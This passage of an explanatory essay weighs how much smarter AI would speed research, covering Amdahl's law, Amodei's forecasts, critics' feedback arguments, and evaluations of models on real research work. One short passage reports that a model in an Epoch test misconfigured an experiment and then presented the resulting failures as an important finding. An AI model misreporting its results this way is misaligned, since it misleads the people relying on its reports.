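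This counts only somewhat against the prediction. The human persuaders could earn bonuses but had no special training, and the sums at stake were small. The quiz takers also thought they were choosing the answer that would earn them money. Misleading someone about a quiz question is easier than persuading them to do something they know will hurt them, such as handing their savings to a stranger. No experiment has yet compared AI with skilled people at that kind of persuasion.

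## Whether better thinking gets more done

A forecaster only has to produce a number, and a persuader may need only a few minutes of conversation. But using patterns to complete tasks also includes work like curing a disease, which takes laboratories, volunteers and years of waiting. A machine could therefore think far better than any person and still finish some tasks only a little sooner.

### Returns to intelligence

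Economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker or one more field. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposes asking in the same way how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. The answer depends on what else the task needs, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots.

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and he calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

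He lists five things that could hold it back. Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, so experiments on them take time. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, which has plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them. Nobody can predict chaotic systems far ahead. Laws, habits and governments slow many changes, sometimes for good reasons. Finally, nothing can break the laws of physics.

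These limits all lie outside the thinker, so greater intelligence does not remove them directly. But Amodei expects a better thinker to find ways around many of them over time. It might learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or help to build a larger particle accelerator. Only the laws of physics would stay completely fixed.

### A project that is 30% thinking

Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks. The researchers spend 30 weeks thinking and 70 weeks on seven experiments, which take ten weeks each and run one after another.

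| Change | Thinking (weeks) | Experiments (weeks) | Total (weeks) | Times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 70 | 100 | 1 |
| Thinking is ten times as fast | 3 | 70 | 73 | 1.37 |
| Thinking is instant | 0 | 70 | 70 | 1.43 |
| Thinking is instant and three experiments are enough | 0 | 30 | 30 | 3.33 |
| The three experiments also run at the same time | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Instant thinking alone makes the project only about 1.4 times as fast, and a thinker ten times as fast as a person gets most of that speedup. Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast.

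The law assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, but a better thinker might not need all seven experiments. The last two rows of the table show that needing fewer experiments can matter much more than speed.

Choosing better experiments can save time even without extra knowledge. Suppose one of 128 vials is contaminated and each test takes a week. Testing the vials individually takes about 64 weeks on average. Someone who mixes drops from half the vials and tests the mixture can rule out half of them in the first week, half of the rest in the second, and find the contaminated vial in seven weeks. No one who runs one test at a time can do better on average, because each yes-or-no result provides at most one bit of information, and identifying one vial among 128 takes seven bits.

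Running the tests together is faster still. Each vial gets a seven-digit binary number from 0 to 127. The first mixture contains a drop from every vial whose first digit is 1, the second a drop from every vial whose second digit is 1, and so on. After a week, the seven results give the contaminated vial's number, with a positive result meaning 1 and a negative result meaning 0. This works only if the test can detect the contaminant when diluted. Getting the answer in less than a week would require a faster test.

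Prediction can also replace some laboratory work. Gene therapies often travel inside a protein shell called a capsid. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 model found a new way to predict the structure of a whole capsid, and that the predictions were accurate for 28 of the 34 capsids it tried. Biologists could use such predictions to avoid making many unpromising designs. They would still have to check the promising ones, because some predictions are wrong and a correct structure does not show that a therapy is safe.

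### Fifty years of biology in five

Amodei guesses that powerful AI could produce the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He thinks more than half of progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He also thinks these discoveries could happen at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

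His evidence is that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck, and that many discoveries came later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

But slow experiments partly caused the delay. In 1987 researchers had seen only an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. Experiments first showed in 2007 that the pattern helped bacteria resist viruses, and the editing tool followed five years later. A better thinker might have guessed the pattern's purpose sooner, but would still have had to test the guess. Hindsight also makes the missed opportunity look clearer than it was, because biologists have found many other odd patterns that turned out to be useless. Scientists who make one famous discovery also get better laboratories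 and more money, which helps them make another.

Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress happening in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years happening in one. These views are compatible. If a treatment needs five rounds of year-long animal experiments, and each round depends on the last, it will take five years however many geniuses work on it. But with enough laboratories, they could develop a thousand such treatments in the same five years.

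Clinical trials might also speed up, because much of the delay comes from testing drugs that hardly work. Suppose half of all patients survive a disease. Researchers would need about 1,600 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, a drug that raises survival to 55%. For a drug that raises it to 90%, they would need about 20 in each group. A more effective drug can therefore be tested on far fewer patients, although researchers still have to wait to see who survives.

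### Whether feedback is the scarce input

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, thinks forecasts like Amodei's overestimate what intelligence can do. He argues in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times) that thinking is powerful only where feedback is fast and clear, as it is in mathematics, coding and weather forecasting. Cancer research lacks such feedback because living bodies take years to respond.

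One of his examples is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Some of the best physicists in the world worked at its Los Alamos laboratory, but the historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that the laboratory accounted for only 4% of the project's cost of almost $2 billion. Another 80% went to plants that produced uranium and plutonium. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been built without scientists, but that scientists alone could not have built it.

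The 4% measures how much money the project could have saved if its most famous thinkers had worked for nothing, not how much they contributed. The plants' uranium and plutonium would have been useless without a working design. Better thinking might also have made the plants cheaper. The project's engineers tried to enrich uranium by spinning it in centrifuges, but gave up. Later centrifuges used about a fiftieth as much electricity as the main method that had replaced the early ones, although engineers needed years of testing to make them work.

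Mukunda also compares two attempts to fly in 1903. Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but he relied on a design that had worked in small models, and his aeroplane fell into the Potomac. The Wrights tested up to 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and built an aeroplane that the pilot could constantly correct. This supports Mukunda's point about feedback. It also supports Amodei's, because somebody had to think of using a wind tunnel to get in minutes the results that would otherwise take a new aeroplane and a dangerous flight.

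Mukunda expects returns to intelligence to fall because people apply it first where feedback is best, which leaves the problems where it helps less. Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found evidence of falling returns in computer chips. Companies now need over 18 times as many research staff to double the number of transistors on a chip as in the early 1970s.

Chips kept improving because companies kept hiring more researchers. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over about four decades, which means it grew by roughly 7% a year and doubled about every decade. No human workforce can grow at that rate forever. If returns keep falling, further progress will depend on a much larger supply of researchers, which AI might provide.

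### More minds instead of better ones

Noah Smith made a similar point in a July 2026 Noahpinion essay, arguing that AI could greatly increase what the economy produces even if people are already close to the limit of intelligence. The number of human minds depends on the birth rate, which is falling, but a country can add artificial minds by investing part of its income in data centres. Smith compares this to discovering how to manufacture land in any city.

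Running more copies of an AI does not remove the limits in Amodei's list. If the 100-week project had a thousand researchers but only one laboratory, they would spend most of their time waiting to use it. With a thousand laboratories, they could finish a thousand projects in 100 weeks, but no project would finish sooner. Smith proposes addressing the shortage of laboratories by building robots as well as data centres. That would increase physical work along with thinking, but robots need factories and materials, which take longer to expand than software takes to copy.

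His second reason concerns skills that nobody has written down. Asia Times, which republished the essay, gives the example of the German company Zeiss, whose mirrors are so smooth that if one were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. No individual at Zeiss knows the whole method, because it consists of countless small tricks spread among employees. Smith suggests that AI could watch such work through cameras and sensors, propose small changes, and learn from the results much faster than people do. This also answers Mukunda, since factory sensors would supply the feedback he considers scarce. It would work best where a change shows its effect within hours, as might happen in polishing glass.

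Smith's third reason is that some parts of nature may follow what he calls "cloud laws", patterns too complicated for a person to grasp but regular enough for a machine to use. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules behind human conversation with little success, and then language models learned to converse, though no one could state the rules. Economies or turbulent air might have similar patterns.

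This reason fits badly with the idea that people are near the limit. Intelligence here means finding and using patterns, so a machine that found many cloud laws would be more intelligent than people, not just more numerous. Smith prefers to attribute this to the machine's computer-like ability to handle huge amounts of data at once. He accepts that François Chollet would then be wrong to think that groups of people with ordinary tools could do as well, because people would have to break each pattern into pieces small enough to explain to one another.

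### How models do at open-ended work

These arguments are all about machines that can do a researcher's whole job. Epoch AI has tested how close present models are by giving them its own employees' work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards that Epoch applies to its staff, so a score of 100% would mean that the company could hand the task over to the model.

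*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so this score does not mean that they did 65% of the job. They did better at clearly defined work, such as data analysis, than at work that required judgement. Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. But when it had to design a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to follow, it crammed in too much information.

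While running an experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then wrongly presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that in November none of six newer models met the staff standard on any task, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of test results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

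Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between test results and real work is growing. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time in the company's own research grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

### Judging which research is worth doing

A researcher with time for only seven experiments has to choose them well. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can make such choices. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from one to five. Four researchers read each set of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

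Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that another researcher would choose the preferred proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models. Two scored near 50%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 50%. Given the margin of error, this is weak evidence that models have become worse at judging research, but there is no sign that they got better at it as they got better at mathematics.

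The test measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. Suppose the researchers' preferred proposal is better in 80% of the pairs. A perfect judge would score 80%, while a judge who copied all the researchers' mistakes would score 100%. *TASTE* can show that a model has worse judgement than people, but it would be a poor way to measure how far a model could surpass them.

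In *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI agents were given the published research in a field up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which were then compared with papers that researchers in the field published in 2026. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions that people pursued but much worse at turning them into specific methods. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to the AI ideas that no person had pursued, which suggests that these ideas were not simply ahead of their time. But the experts were judging how likely the ideas were to succeed, and experts can be wrong about unfamiliar ideas.

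### A ceiling, missing feedback or present training

People already meet Epoch's standard, so its tasks allow better work than the models produce. The researchers in *TASTE* did better than the models when given the same proposals, so a lack of information does not explain that gap. A limit near the human level would not explain why the models do worse than people, either here or in METR's examples.

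Missing feedback is a better explanation for weak research judgement, since developers may have to wait a year to learn whether a proposal was good. Business has the same problem. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes asking Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment sellers about the parks and waterworks that towns are planning. It read public documents from 201 local governments to write the first issues. Nobody will know whether the newsletter was a good choice until customers either pay for it or don't.

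But some of the failures happened when feedback was available. The 22% of runs without an answer were a sign that something had gone wrong, and GPT-6 Astra misread them. A person with experience of such experiments would probably have checked the output limit first. The mistake looks like a weakness in how developers train models, and more data from the world would not help a model that misinterprets it.

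The *TASTE* results also suggest that Fable 5 does worse when both proposals answer the same question. It chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it chose correctly in only four of the other 18, and random guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that in same-question pairs, models pay too much attention to how directly each proposal answers the question. They think future models could close the gap with people.

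Training can improve this sort of judgement where a record of past decisions exists. Language models trained on journals' decisions about which papers to publish have judged new research pitches better than panels of editors. But editors' decisions are an imperfect guide to which research is valuable, so a model trained on them may learn a field's fashions along with its standards.

Actual results would be a better guide. Researchers could carry out several hundred cheap proposals, show models and people the results of half, and ask them to predict which of the rest worked. If the models then overtook the people, missing feedback would have been the main obstacle. If both improved and levelled off at the same accuracy, the proposals might not contain enough information for anyone to do better. Such a study is practical in AI, where many experiments take only hours, but collecting as many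 results from cancer trials could take decades.
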